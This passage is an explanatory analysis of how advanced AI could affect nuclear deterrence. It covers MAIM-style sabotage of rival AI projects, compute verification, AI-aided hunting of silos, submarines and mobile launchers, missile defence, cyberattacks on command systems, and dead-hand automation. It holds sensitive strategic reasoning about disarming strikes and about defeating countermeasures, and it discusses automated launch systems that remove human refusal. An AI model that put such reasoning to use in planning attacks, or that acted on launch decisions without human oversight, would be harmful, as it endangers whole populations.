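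Computing power may be easier to verify. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage suggests that inspectors could work out how a country had used most of its advanced chips, since each chip can do only so many calculations a second. The country would have to keep the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute", below an acceptable level. If it has ten million chips and a recursion would take one million, inspectors must account for more than 90 percent of the chips. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 250,000, inspectors must account for more than 97.5 percent. A red line based on computing power therefore has to be lowered as algorithms improve, which requires someone to notice the improvement.

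Brundage also distinguishes between enforcing an agreed standard and attacking out of fear. A state that has signed an agreement knows what counts as a violation and may have a chance to correct it. MAIM's supporters eventually want something like this, but a government that has agreed to detailed inspections may have less need for the threat of sabotage.

### What if sabotage fails, or the victim hits back?

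A state can rebuild a ruined data centre or train its model elsewhere. It might also learn to spread the work over many sites, or put the most important equipment underground. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also thought that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might then be able to prevent an attack.

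The RAND critics also argued that a state that stops its AI project for fear of sabotage loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope that sabotage fails. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 and the project costs 1. If sabotage can only destroy the project, it must have more than a 99 percent chance of success to make racing worse than stopping. If sabotage would also start a conflict in which the state lost 100, a chance of about 50 percent would be enough. Most of the deterrent effect in this example comes from the fear of a wider conflict.

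Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence altogether. A determined state would have to spend time and money protecting its project, which would slow it down. It might also choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it wanted. MAIM only has to hold for some years, until governments can set up a more reliable system of inspection.

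The value of a delay depends on the size of the lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If sabotage set the leader back six months and the follower kept working, the follower could catch up. The two would then still be competing, with less trust between them, unless they used the time to negotiate.

More alarmingly, the victim of sabotage might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney think China might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case its threat to sabotage American AI would not be believable. Today most people consider it normal to train an AI model and outrageous to bomb a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments understand what is at stake. In their view, a bid for total dominance is itself an act of aggression, so sabotaging it would be self-defence.

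The timing favours the leader, which can use nuclear deterrence to protect its data centres while the project is under way, even if superintelligence could one day defeat that deterrence. The outcome may then depend on which side is willing to run more risk, as in Fearon's auction. The follower would believe it was defending its independence, and the leader its own territory. If both considered these interests vital, neither would have much reason to back down.

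Delaney estimated the chance that MAIM would work, assuming that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he thought there was a 60 percent chance that it would delay American development by at least six months. If that happened, he gave a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives a chance of about 25 percent that MAIM works as its supporters expect. The same figures give a chance of about 17 percent that China causes such a delay and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they make the dangerous outcome only somewhat less likely than success.

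### Exposed or protected?

Some of MAIM's critics would rather make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China watch each other closely, keep up in AI research and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Above all, he wants each country to prepare to withstand AI-enabled attacks, partly by dispersing and protecting its data centres. He hopes to recreate the Cold War's guaranteed retaliation by preserving many different ways to strike back. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

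This depends on AI progressing gradually enough for the follower to adapt. Mazarr thinks it will, and says that neither government seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. If either came to expect one, a promise not to attack would probably not last long.

MAIM's supporters want to leave data centres exposed so that nobody can safely make a bid for dominance, while Mazarr wants to protect them so that nobody gains by attacking first. This choice is harder for data centres than for nuclear missile submarines. Hiding a submarine protects a state's ability to retaliate without helping it build better weapons, but the same data centre could help a state retaliate after an attack or win the race to superintelligence. A state that began hiding its data centres to protect its ability to retaliate could therefore give its rivals a reason to attack before it finished.

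## Could AI find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they fire?

Fearon's argument that North Korea can hold off a far stronger country fails if the stronger country can destroy North Korea's missiles before they are launched. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who worked on technology competition with China, think the stakes of the AI race depend on whether AI makes such an attack possible. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, they explained why they expect countries to remain able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that from the mid-2030s a state with a large lead in AI might be able to build what it needs for a disarming strike.

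The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press set out the worry that a state could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces in 2017, before today's AI, and summarized it in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them (putting them in reinforced silos), hiding them, and having a lot of them. Lieber and Press argued that accurate missiles were defeating hardening, better sensors were making weapons harder to hide, and cuts since the Cold War had reduced their number. They still thought a state could build a force that would survive an attack, but expected weaker states to find this increasingly hard.

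### What still protects a silo?

Rivals know where each other's silos are, so a silo has to withstand a nuclear explosion nearby. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo. Lieber and Press estimate that the chance had risen to about 90 percent by 2017, because submarines could determine their own position more accurately and missiles had better guidance.

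This is the *h* in Burns's formula, and the change greatly reduces the number of warheads an attacker needs. To leave each silo only a 1 percent chance of surviving, an attacker needs 49 warheads per silo if *h* is 9 percent, but only two if it is 90 percent. For 200 silos, the total falls from 9,800 warheads to 400. Even then, two silos would survive on average, and the attacker would have only a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200. A third warhead for each silo would raise that chance to 82 percent.

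AI can add little to an attacker's existing ability to destroy silos. If better guidance raised *h* from 90 to 99 percent, one warhead could be as likely to destroy a silo as two are at 90 percent. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* still describes American silos as highly survivable against anything short of several high-yield strikes each. That is close to Lieber and Press's estimate of two accurate warheads per silo. Silos now protect a country mainly by using up the attacker's warheads.

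The victim can also launch its silo-based missiles before the attack arrives. A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, which may be long enough for the victim to detect the attack and fire, a policy called launch on warning. Pimpale notes that an attacker could shorten this time by using submarines close to the coast, whose missiles could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes on a low path. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of Pimpale's argument, cites an estimate by Lieber and Press that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand what was happening and respond. But the attacker would have to move many submarines into position over several months without alarming anyone, and Pimpale considers this coordination the biggest uncertainty in the plan.

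Greater accuracy may also make leaders more willing to attack. A missile that lands within a few metres of a silo can destroy it with a much smaller warhead. Pimpale thinks this could lower the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which is within the range of death tolls in wars that governments have been willing to start.

### Why is a submarine so hard to find?

Seawater blocks nearly all radar and radio waves, so navies search for submarines mostly by sound. Only low-pitched sound travels far underwater, and the sea distorts it on the way. Modern submarines are very quiet compared with the ocean around them, which is getting noisier as shipping increases. Winter-Levy says submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. Warming water also changes how sound travels, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) predicts that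 this will affect how well submarines can hide.

The size of the ocean makes submarines even harder to find. Active sonar, which sends out sound and detects the echo, can find even a silent submarine, but Pimpale puts its range at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres. A very sensitive magnetic detector that China developed in 2017 might find one six kilometres away. If a fleet patrols ten million square miles of ocean, watching all of it at once would take between 820 and 3,300 sonar ships, or about 230,000 magnetic detectors. Making magnetic detectors more sensitive would extend their range only slowly, because a magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector must become eight times as sensitive to double its range.

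During the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines without searching the open ocean. The submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach their patrol areas in the Atlantic, so the US Navy lined the gap with underwater microphones and sent aircraft and attack submarines after whatever they picked up. Once the Soviet Union had longer-range missiles, it kept its submarines close to home. The United States followed them with microphones towed behind ships and information from tapped cables like the one the *Halibut* found. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s recalled, "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

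Missile submarines have therefore failed to stay hidden before, when the navy operating them was slow to adapt. They have probably become harder to find since. In 2018 a retired American naval intelligence officer doubted that the United States could be sure of finding China's missile submarines once a crisis began, even though they are noisier than Russia's.

AI could help most by combining weak clues. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that a submarine is in a particular patch of sea, and a microphone there picks up a sound 50 times as likely if a submarine is present. The chance rises to only one in 20,000, which is hardly enough to justify sending an aircraft. But if a magnetic detector, a radar image of the surface and an intercepted message all point to the same patch just as strongly, the four clues multiply the odds by 50⁴, or 6.25 million, and the chance rises to 86 percent.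 Machine learning could do this for thousands of sensors at once and pick out faint patterns that people would miss.

The clues multiply like this only if they are independent. A fishing boat can make noise, disturb the water and set off a magnetic detector all at once, so three clues may be little better evidence of a submarine than one. The defender can also create false clues, for example by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

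In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies in this debate, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI that processes passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse) would improve detection. He expects the gains from AI to be gradual and thinks it highly unlikely that missile submarines will come under threat in the coming decades.

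Pimpale has more hope for satellites. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, even at night and through cloud. Laser satellites could detect even a stationary submarine if it is within about 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Neither method works under ice. Satellites would detect a submarine only briefly, so Pimpale would use underwater drones to follow it from then on. The drones would need a quiet source of power, perhaps a small nuclear reactor, and would have to navigate for months without human help, which AI could make easier.

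A submarine that goes deeper and slower leaves less of a wake, makes less noise and may get out of the laser's reach. This simple countermeasure can weaken several sensors at once, which is a serious problem for a plan that depends on combining them. Pimpale accepts that none of these technologies is decisive alone. Sanchez seems to have the better argument about sensors that people can already describe.

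### Why isn't finding most of them enough?

As with the ten hidden missiles in Waltz's small force, an attacker would have to find every submarine to prevent retaliation. With a 90 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines, it would have only a 35 percent chance of finding them all. Missing one submarine would be far worse than missing one missile, because a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Even with a 99 percent chance of finding each submarine, the attacker would run a one in ten risk of retaliation on that scale.

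| Submarines at sea | Chance of finding all, at 90% each | Chance of finding all, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |

Most countries keep only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea in peacetime. The others are in port, at known locations, so a surprise attacker might have to find only the few at sea. This matters most to Britain, which has all its nuclear weapons on submarines. A government that expects trouble can send more of its fleet to sea, which quickly reduces the attacker's chances.

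The table assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently, but a real breakthrough might expose every submarine or none. If a new sensor has a 90 percent chance of working perfectly and otherwise finds nothing, the attacker's chance of finding all ten submarines is 90 percent, not the 35 percent that independent searches would give. A new invention could therefore be more dangerous than steady progress that gives the same average chance of finding each submarine.

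The attacker would still have to know that the invention worked. It could test the sensor in peacetime by counting the submarines missing from port and sending ships to the places where the sensor had located them. But it could never rehearse the attack, which would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos within minutes of each other. With a 90 percent chance of complete success against each of the three, it would have only a 73 percent chance against all of them. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty would believe it, let alone launch hundreds of warheads because of it.

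Some strategists think an attack could be worthwhile even if a few weapons survived, a view they call damage limitation. Winter-Levy describes their long-running dispute with those who think a strike is pointless unless it destroys practically everything. Damage limitation has long been US policy. Its supporters say that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that rivals are more likely to believe American threats if they think the United States could limit the damage. China has about 620 warheads, so a strike that destroyed 90 percent would leave about 62, and one that destroyed 99 percent would leave about six.

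By the earlier formula, an attacker that would lose a thousand times what it hopes to gain can accept only about a 0.1 percent chance of retaliation. If damage limitation reduces the loss to a hundred times the gain, the limit rises to about 1 percent, so the attacker would still need to be about 99 percent sure of escaping retaliation. Damage limitation could matter more if a government in a crisis already believes that nuclear war is coming, because waiting then also looks disastrous.

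### How far can a missile launcher drive?

Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on large trucks. In peacetime these mobile launchers mostly stay in garrisons, where an attacker could hit them as easily as a building. In a crisis they leave, drive at night or under cloud, and hide in tunnels or beneath bridges and netting.

A launcher that moves at 50 kilometres an hour can be up to 25 kilometres away after half an hour. It could then be anywhere in a circle of about 1,960 square kilometres (π × 25²). The area grows with the square of the time, so information that is half as old cuts the area to a quarter.

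| Time from last sighting to impact | Greatest distance driven | Area where the launcher could be |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25 km | 1,960 km² |
| 10 minutes | 8.3 km | 218 km² |
| 5 minutes | 4.2 km | 55 km² |
| 1 minute | 0.8 km | 2.2 km² |

An attacker that can't locate a launcher exactly can bombard the whole area. If one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, it covers about 28 square kilometres. The attacker would need at least 70 warheads to cover the largest circle, eight for the second and one for the smallest. Destroying 100 launchers would therefore take at least 7,000 warheads with the largest circle, nearly twice the American stockpile, and 100 with the smallest. Real launchers can't drive straight across country in every direction, so the true figures would be lower, but an attacker with more recent information would still need fewer warheads.

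Pimpale estimates that radar satellites currently pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. A larger constellation could watch it continuously. In 2028, the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a system for tracking moving vehicles. But even under continuous tracking, a launcher can keep driving while the missile is in the air. Unless the attacker can send the missile a new target during a ten-minute flight, the launcher could be anywhere within an area of 218 square kilometres when the missile arrives.

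An attacker also has to recognise the launcher in an image. The United States collects more satellite images than its analysts can look at, so AI already does some of this work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long of MIT notes that the agency responsible for American satellite intelligence uses machine learning for much of its initial image processing, and that the US military bases much of its targeting on these images. China shows its launchers in parades, and pictures of them can be used to train such systems.

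Mistaking ordinary trucks for launchers could be as troublesome as missing launchers. In a hypothetical country with 100 launchers and 100,000 other heavy trucks, a system that recognised 99 percent of the launchers but mistook 1 percent of the trucks for launchers would produce about 1,100 targets, only 99 of them real. If AI cut the share of trucks mistaken for launchers to one in 10,000, there would be about 109 targets, few enough to attack. But the system would still miss one launcher, and these figures assume that nobody is trying to fool it.

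The defender can do a lot without advanced technology. It can build decoys, jam the radar, drive its launchers faster, or keep them under cover when satellites pass overhead. In a crisis it could attack the satellites. It can also cover roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar just as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, and add cloth to block cameras. Lalwani cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could also improve military deception.

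*Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (Thomas MacDonald, 2023) argues that earlier studies vastly underestimated how hard mobile launchers are to track because they implicitly assumed that crews would not operate them in the best way. MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat radar satellites.

Pimpale thinks that the defender could put such countermeasures in place within months, but that the attacker could get around some of them. For example, a laser on a satellite might detect exhaust gases leaking through the mesh. The defender could then seal and ventilate the tunnels, or use electric launchers, at greater expense.

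Confining mobile launchers to tunnels also loses some of the advantage of mobility. Mesh and cloth can hide the launchers cheaply, but if the network is short, an attacker may be able to destroy all of it. Suppose 100 launchers share 480 kilometres of covered road. If each warhead destroys everything within three kilometres, it covers six kilometres of road, so 80 warheads could destroy all 100 launchers without the attacker knowing where any of them were. To make the attacker use 500 warheads, the defender would need 3,000 kilometres of covered road.

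### Can research outrun the defence?

AI that analyses existing data is limited by what today's sensors pick up, but AI that does research might invent better sensors or make existing ones much cheaper. Pimpale mentions a small detector for neutrinos, particles that stream out of a submarine's reactor and that no shielding can stop. One large existing detector uses about 50,000 tons of water. Shrinking one enough to hunt submarines might require quantum effects that nobody has shown to be possible.

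Pimpale argues mainly that AI could lower the cost of a disarming strike, without relying on new physics. He thinks such strikes have been out of reach because searching the oceans and tracking every launcher would be too expensive. If a new silo and its missile cost the defender $50 million, and destroying them costs the attacker $60 million, the defender can keep building. If AI cuts the attacker's costs to a tenth while the defender's stay the same, the attacker spends only $6 million for every $50 million the defender spends.

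A tenfold cut in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence. Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American companies that launch satellites, devote 28 to 48 percent of their spending to research and development and another 21 or 22 percent to administration. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall by only about half to two-thirds. A tenfold cut would also require saving roughly 70 to 80 percent of what they spend on production and launches.

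Pimpale replies that parts are expensive largely because of their design and testing. A device used to determine which way a satellite is pointing can cost more than $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. This is a good point about equipment that companies make in small numbers, but a state ordering thousands of identical satellites would already spread the design costs across all of them, so AI would save it less money.

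The attacker also needs time to build. Pimpale's estimates assume a lot of help from AI, while *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives the timetable for an existing American programme.

| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| Covers and decoys for mobile launchers | Months |
| Satellites and drones to find submarines | 2–4 years |
| A new type of submarine, with advanced AI | 5–7 years |
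| First American *Columbia*-class submarine | 11 years (2020–2031) |

If the defender notices the satellites going up, it has plenty of time to hide its launchers. Submarines are harder to protect. If the defender's only response were to build quieter ones, it would be vulnerable for one to five years, by Pimpale's figures. It could also take quicker measures, such as changing patrol routes, keeping more submarines at sea and using decoys, but it might not know which of these worked against the new sensors.

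Generous and colleagues, who work at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that upgrades to existing weapons could keep up with AI-driven research. They would rather prepare many different ways to retaliate, so that one breakthrough could not defeat them all. They admit that this could start an arms race.

The size of the lead matters as much as these construction times. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If it stayed that small, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished a two-to-four-year project, and could use it to design countermeasures. The capability-gap argument therefore holds only if the lead grows to several years or AI shortens construction much more than Pimpale expects. He thinks the lead could grow if governments kept AI research secret and the leader's AI sped up its own development.

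*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the answer depends on the country. The United States probably could not disarm China, according to the paper, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its weapons would protect it only for a while. Small nuclear powers would be much easier to disarm. This seems more convincing than a single answer for every country, and it resembles Burns's model, in which a small force with few launch sites is far easier to destroy.

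A very fast advance in AI is the hardest case for Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. If a system went from below human ability to far above it within months, a state might become vulnerable before it could respond. Physics would still limit the sensors, and armed forces would need time to test the technology and change their plans, though he says no one can know how long that would take.

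A state that got better at analysing data it already collects might give rivals no warning, whereas new factories and satellite launches would give some. Winter-Levy thinks a state could gain a dangerous advantage this way without the other side noticing. Better analysis could not find a submarine that left no trace in the data, but it might reveal launchers that appeared in many photographs and that analysts had failed to recognise.

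A government that can't rule out that a rival's AI could find and destroy its nuclear forces may act as though it can. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) predicts that better tracking will lead to larger arsenals, since building more weapons is one way to make up for being easier to find. A government might also let lower-ranking commanders decide when to launch, or plan to fire as soon as it detects an attack. The Federation of American Scientists warns that states may feel they must use their weapons before an attacker with AI finds them. That fear could help start a nuclear war even if the AI could never have found every weapon.

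## Could AI stop the retaliation that survives a first strike?

An attacker that misses a few of its victim's nuclear weapons might still escape retaliation. It could shoot the missiles down in flight or block the order to fire them. Wohlstetter included both dangers in his six hurdles for a retaliatory force, and AI might help an attacker with either.

### Where can a defence catch a missile?

A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for the first three to five minutes (the boost phase). Its warheads then separate and coast through space for most of the flight (the midcourse phase). In about the last minute (the terminal phase), they fall through the atmosphere towards their targets.

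A missile is the best target during its boost phase, when it is bright, fairly slow and still carrying all its warheads and decoys, so one hit destroys everything. But the interceptor has to be nearby. The Congressional Budget Office's *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review* reviewed several studies of interceptors carried by aircraft. All of them concluded that the aircraft would have to fly close to or inside the airspace of the country launching the missile. That might be possible near North Korea, but hardly over missile fields deep inside Russia or China.

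The midcourse phase gives the defence more time, but it is also where decoys work best. Space has no air to slow a light object down, so a balloon shaped like a warhead follows the same path as a real warhead. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that existing midcourse defences can't tell the two apart and have to waste interceptors on decoys. In 2000 the Pentagon was already planning satellites to help distinguish them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Official Projections of NMD Costs Rise by Billions* (2000).

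Air resistance exposes light decoys in the terminal phase, but by then the defence has only seconds to act and can protect only a small area.

### How many warheads get through?

A defence can use several layers, so that each one fires at whatever the previous one missed. If *N* warheads face *k* independent layers, and each layer stops a share *s* of them, the expected number of hits is

*N*(1 − *s*)ᵏ.

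If 100 warheads face two layers of defence that each stop 90 percent, on average ten get past the first layer and one gets past both. Each warhead has a 1 percent chance of getting through, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A defender that can stop 99 percent of warheads would probably still lose a city.

The results change if the defender has already destroyed most of its rival's weapons on the ground. The table applies the same two layers to China's roughly 620 warheads.

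| What China has left to fire | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| All 620 warheads | 6.2 | 99.8% |
| 62, after a strike that destroys 90% | 0.6 | 46% |
| 6, after a strike that destroys 99% | 0.06 | 6% |

Missile defence is therefore most useful to a state that strikes first. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also argues that a defence doesn't have to work alone if it only needs to intercept the missiles that survive a first strike. Even so, in the earlier example, where the attacker stood to lose a thousand times what it could gain, a 6 percent chance of losing a city is 60 times the limit.

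The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently and never run out of interceptors. If the decoys that fool the first layer always fool the second, ten of the 100 warheads get through instead of one. If the first layer can fire at only ten warheads at a time, it stops nine instead of 90, and the second layer lets through about nine of the remaining 91.

### What is the United States building?

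President Trump ordered a national missile defence in January 2025 to protect the United States against Russia and China as well as smaller powers. The programme, now called Golden Dome, includes plans for interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles during the boost phase. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system broadly able to do what the order asked would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

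Most of that money would go to the orbiting interceptors. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's reasoning. An interceptor has to orbit low enough to reach a missile within a few minutes, but a satellite in a low orbit can't stay over one place. CBO calculated that keeping 20 interceptors within reach at any moment, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles, would take 7,800 in orbit, so only about one in 390 would be in range at a time.

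Atmospheric drag would bring each satellite down after about five years, so the United States would need to build some 30,000 of them over two decades. The interceptors would cost $743 billion in all, or about $74 billion for each missile they could engage at once. A new silo and its missile cost $50 million in the earlier example, so a rival could add nearly 1,500 missiles for what the United States would spend to engage one more. Cheaper launches wouldn't help much, because launches account for less than 5 percent of the total.

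CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm this system with the missiles they already have. That may not reassure them much, because a first strike could leave them with far fewer. If China had six left, a system able to engage ten might be large enough to stop them. CBO thought both countries might enlarge their arsenals in response to the system.

The Pentagon's own plan is smaller. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, put its cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in September he prioritised stopping attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on American leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, would link existing defences. The second, due by 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons.

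A defence that protected only leaders and command posts would make American retaliation more certain without threatening any other country's ability to retaliate. But Russia and China cannot know that the United States will limit its defence to those targets.

The orbiting interceptors are still at an early stage. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Funding is also uncertain. The administration wanted to fund much of the 2027 programme through a special budget bill that Senate leaders thought was unlikely to pass. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that Senate appropriators cut the $17 billion request in November and warned that relying on such bills "threatens" the programme. Their draft offered $9.4 billion in regular funds, according to the Senate Appropriations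 Committee's *Defense, 2027*. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the programme's deputy director said in November that work was continuing with the previous year's money.

### Could AI make missile defence work?

AI could help a missile defence detect launches and decide to fire sooner. Suppose a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds, and the defence takes 60 of them to detect the launch and decide to fire. The interceptor then has 120 seconds to reach its target. If AI cut the delay to 30 seconds, the interceptor would have 150 seconds and could start from 25 percent farther away. Each satellite would cover about 56 percent more area, so the United States would need about 5,000 satellites instead of 7,800 to defend against ten missiles. That is still a lot of satellites, and a rival could cancel the gain by building missiles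 that burn for 30 seconds less.

AI might also help a missile defence tell warheads from decoys. If 100 warheads arrive with 900 decoys, a defence that can't tell them apart has 1,000 targets. A system that recognised 98 percent of the warheads and mistook 10 percent of the decoys for warheads would cut that to 188, but the defence wouldn't fire at the other two warheads. The system would have to learn from guesses about what the rival's decoys look like, and the rival could change its decoys or disguise its warheads as decoys.

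AI might also make interceptors cheaper to design and build, as Pimpale expects it to do for satellites. If it cut the cost of the orbiting interceptors in CBO's estimate by 90 percent, they would still cost over $7 billion for each missile they could engage, about 150 times the price of the silo and missile in the example.

A rival doesn't have to rely on ballistic missiles, either. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists new Russian weapons meant to get around missile defences, including nuclear-powered cruise missiles, underwater drones and hypersonic glide vehicles, which can manoeuvre in flight. Russia is also developing a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon, which could presumably destroy interceptors in orbit. A desperate state might smuggle a bomb into its enemy's country. Each of these needs a different defence, so success against one wouldn't help much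 against the others.

AI-assisted missile defence is therefore a poor way to escape retaliation from a large arsenal. It is more dangerous to small nuclear powers, and to any power that has already lost most of its weapons. Even a state with a large lead would need years to build the system, and its rivals could watch the launches.

### Can the order to fire get through?

A missile that survives an attack is useless if its crew never gets the order to fire. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the American command system's main jobs as detecting an attack, planning a response, connecting the president with advisers, sending orders and managing the forces. The system has to follow what officers call the always/never rule, which means that nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never work without that order.

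An attack on the command system could disable many weapons at once, whereas an attacker has to find submarines and mobile launchers one at a time. If every launch order passes through the same faulty software, a single intrusion could stop the whole force from launching. An intruder might instead keep the warning sensors from detecting an attack, so that missiles are still in their silos when it arrives.

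Fearon expects the effects of such a cyberattack to be temporary, but a temporary effect could be enough. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an attack on the command system could delay the victim's decision for minutes or hours, so the attacker would no longer have to destroy every weapon at almost the same moment.

Three features make such an attack harder. The first is separation from outside networks. A hacker on the internet can't directly reach a computer that isn't connected to it. Much of the American system also uses old analogue technology, which the United States is now replacing with digital equipment. Hays expects the new equipment to be faster and more resilient but also to introduce new weaknesses. Even an isolated computer needs parts and updates, which an attacker may be able to tamper with before they arrive.

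Having several ways to send orders also helps. The United States has used satellites, ground-based radio and airborne command posts. If there were five independent routes and an attacker had an 80 percent chance of cutting each one, it would have a 33 percent chance of cutting all five. If AI raised its chance against each route to 95 percent, its chance of cutting all five would rise to 77 percent. These figures assume that the routes fail independently, which they wouldn't if they shared the same faulty software.

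AI can help the defender find these faults first. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions cybersecurity for nuclear command systems among the areas where the Pentagon is still making progress with AI.

Finally, a government can give commanders authority in advance to fire if they lose contact with it, so that an attacker gains much less by cutting communications. Each British prime minister, for example, writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. But advance authority makes the "always" half of the rule easier to satisfy by weakening the "never" half, since a commander might mistake a broken radio for the end of the government.

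An attacker also can't rehearse a cyberattack on the real system without risking discovery. A cyberattack on a state with varied communications and some pre-delegated authority is more likely to cause confusion than to prevent retaliation altogether.

### Should a machine retaliate?

A state that fears losing its leaders could let a machine take over part of their job. The Soviet Union developed such a system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, during the Cold War. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) gives the usual account. If Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the launch order, which a human still had to act on.

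The purpose was defensive, since an enemy had less reason to kill the leaders if doing so would not prevent retaliation. The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a dead hand of its own.

Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could use automation to coerce other states as well as to defend itself. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens Britain with nuclear attack if it comes to Estonia's aid. The threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would be irrational, given that Britain could retaliate, and would break a strong norm against using nuclear weapons. Neither consideration would stop a computer programmed to fire when British forces cross a certain line.

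If Britain values Estonia's freedom at 1 and puts the damage from a nuclear attack at 100, it should intervene as long as the chance of attack is below about 1 percent. It might think there was a 0.1 percent chance that a human leader would carry out the threat, and intervene. If it thought there was a 5 percent chance that the machine would do so, it would stay out.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. When Russia's threat in the Estonian scenario relied on automation, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

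This evidence is useful, especially because the respondents include politicians, but they were reacting to an imaginary crisis in which they were told that the threat was automated. A real government would have to prove to its enemy that its threat was automated. Showing the enemy the software might reveal how to defeat it, and the enemy could still suspect a secret off switch. NATO might also treat the threat as a bluff, or automate its own response.

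An automated system could start a war by accident. If it has a 1 percent chance each year of triggering falsely, the chance of an accidental launch over 20 years is 18 percent. If a human officer catches nine out of ten of those errors, the chance falls to 2 percent. If two rivals both had automated systems, a mistaken launch by one could trigger the other, because the attack would be real. Automation makes the threat more believable by removing the person who might refuse to carry it out, but that person might also notice a mistake.

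### Will AI cause false alarms or catch them?

AI can affect a launch decision without controlling any weapons. It might analyse data from warning sensors, estimate what an enemy intends or suggest responses. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, didn't believe the warning, so he reported a malfunction. Horowitz fears that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust the machine.

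One problem is that an AI system learns from many examples, and there has never been a large nuclear missile attack to learn from. Developers have to use simulations, and a real event might not look like any of them. An enemy or a third party could also feed the system false data.

People also tend to trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment that Horowitz cites, people monitored a system either alone or with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to point out and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

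AI could also undermine one of the best existing safeguards. After false alarms in 1979 and 1980, the Pentagon called for confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. If each gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, both should do so on the same day only about once in 2,700 years. But if a single AI model combines the two into one answer for officers, and makes its own mistake on one day in 100,000, the average wait for a false alarm falls to less than 270 years. Officers should still be able to see each sensor's report separately.

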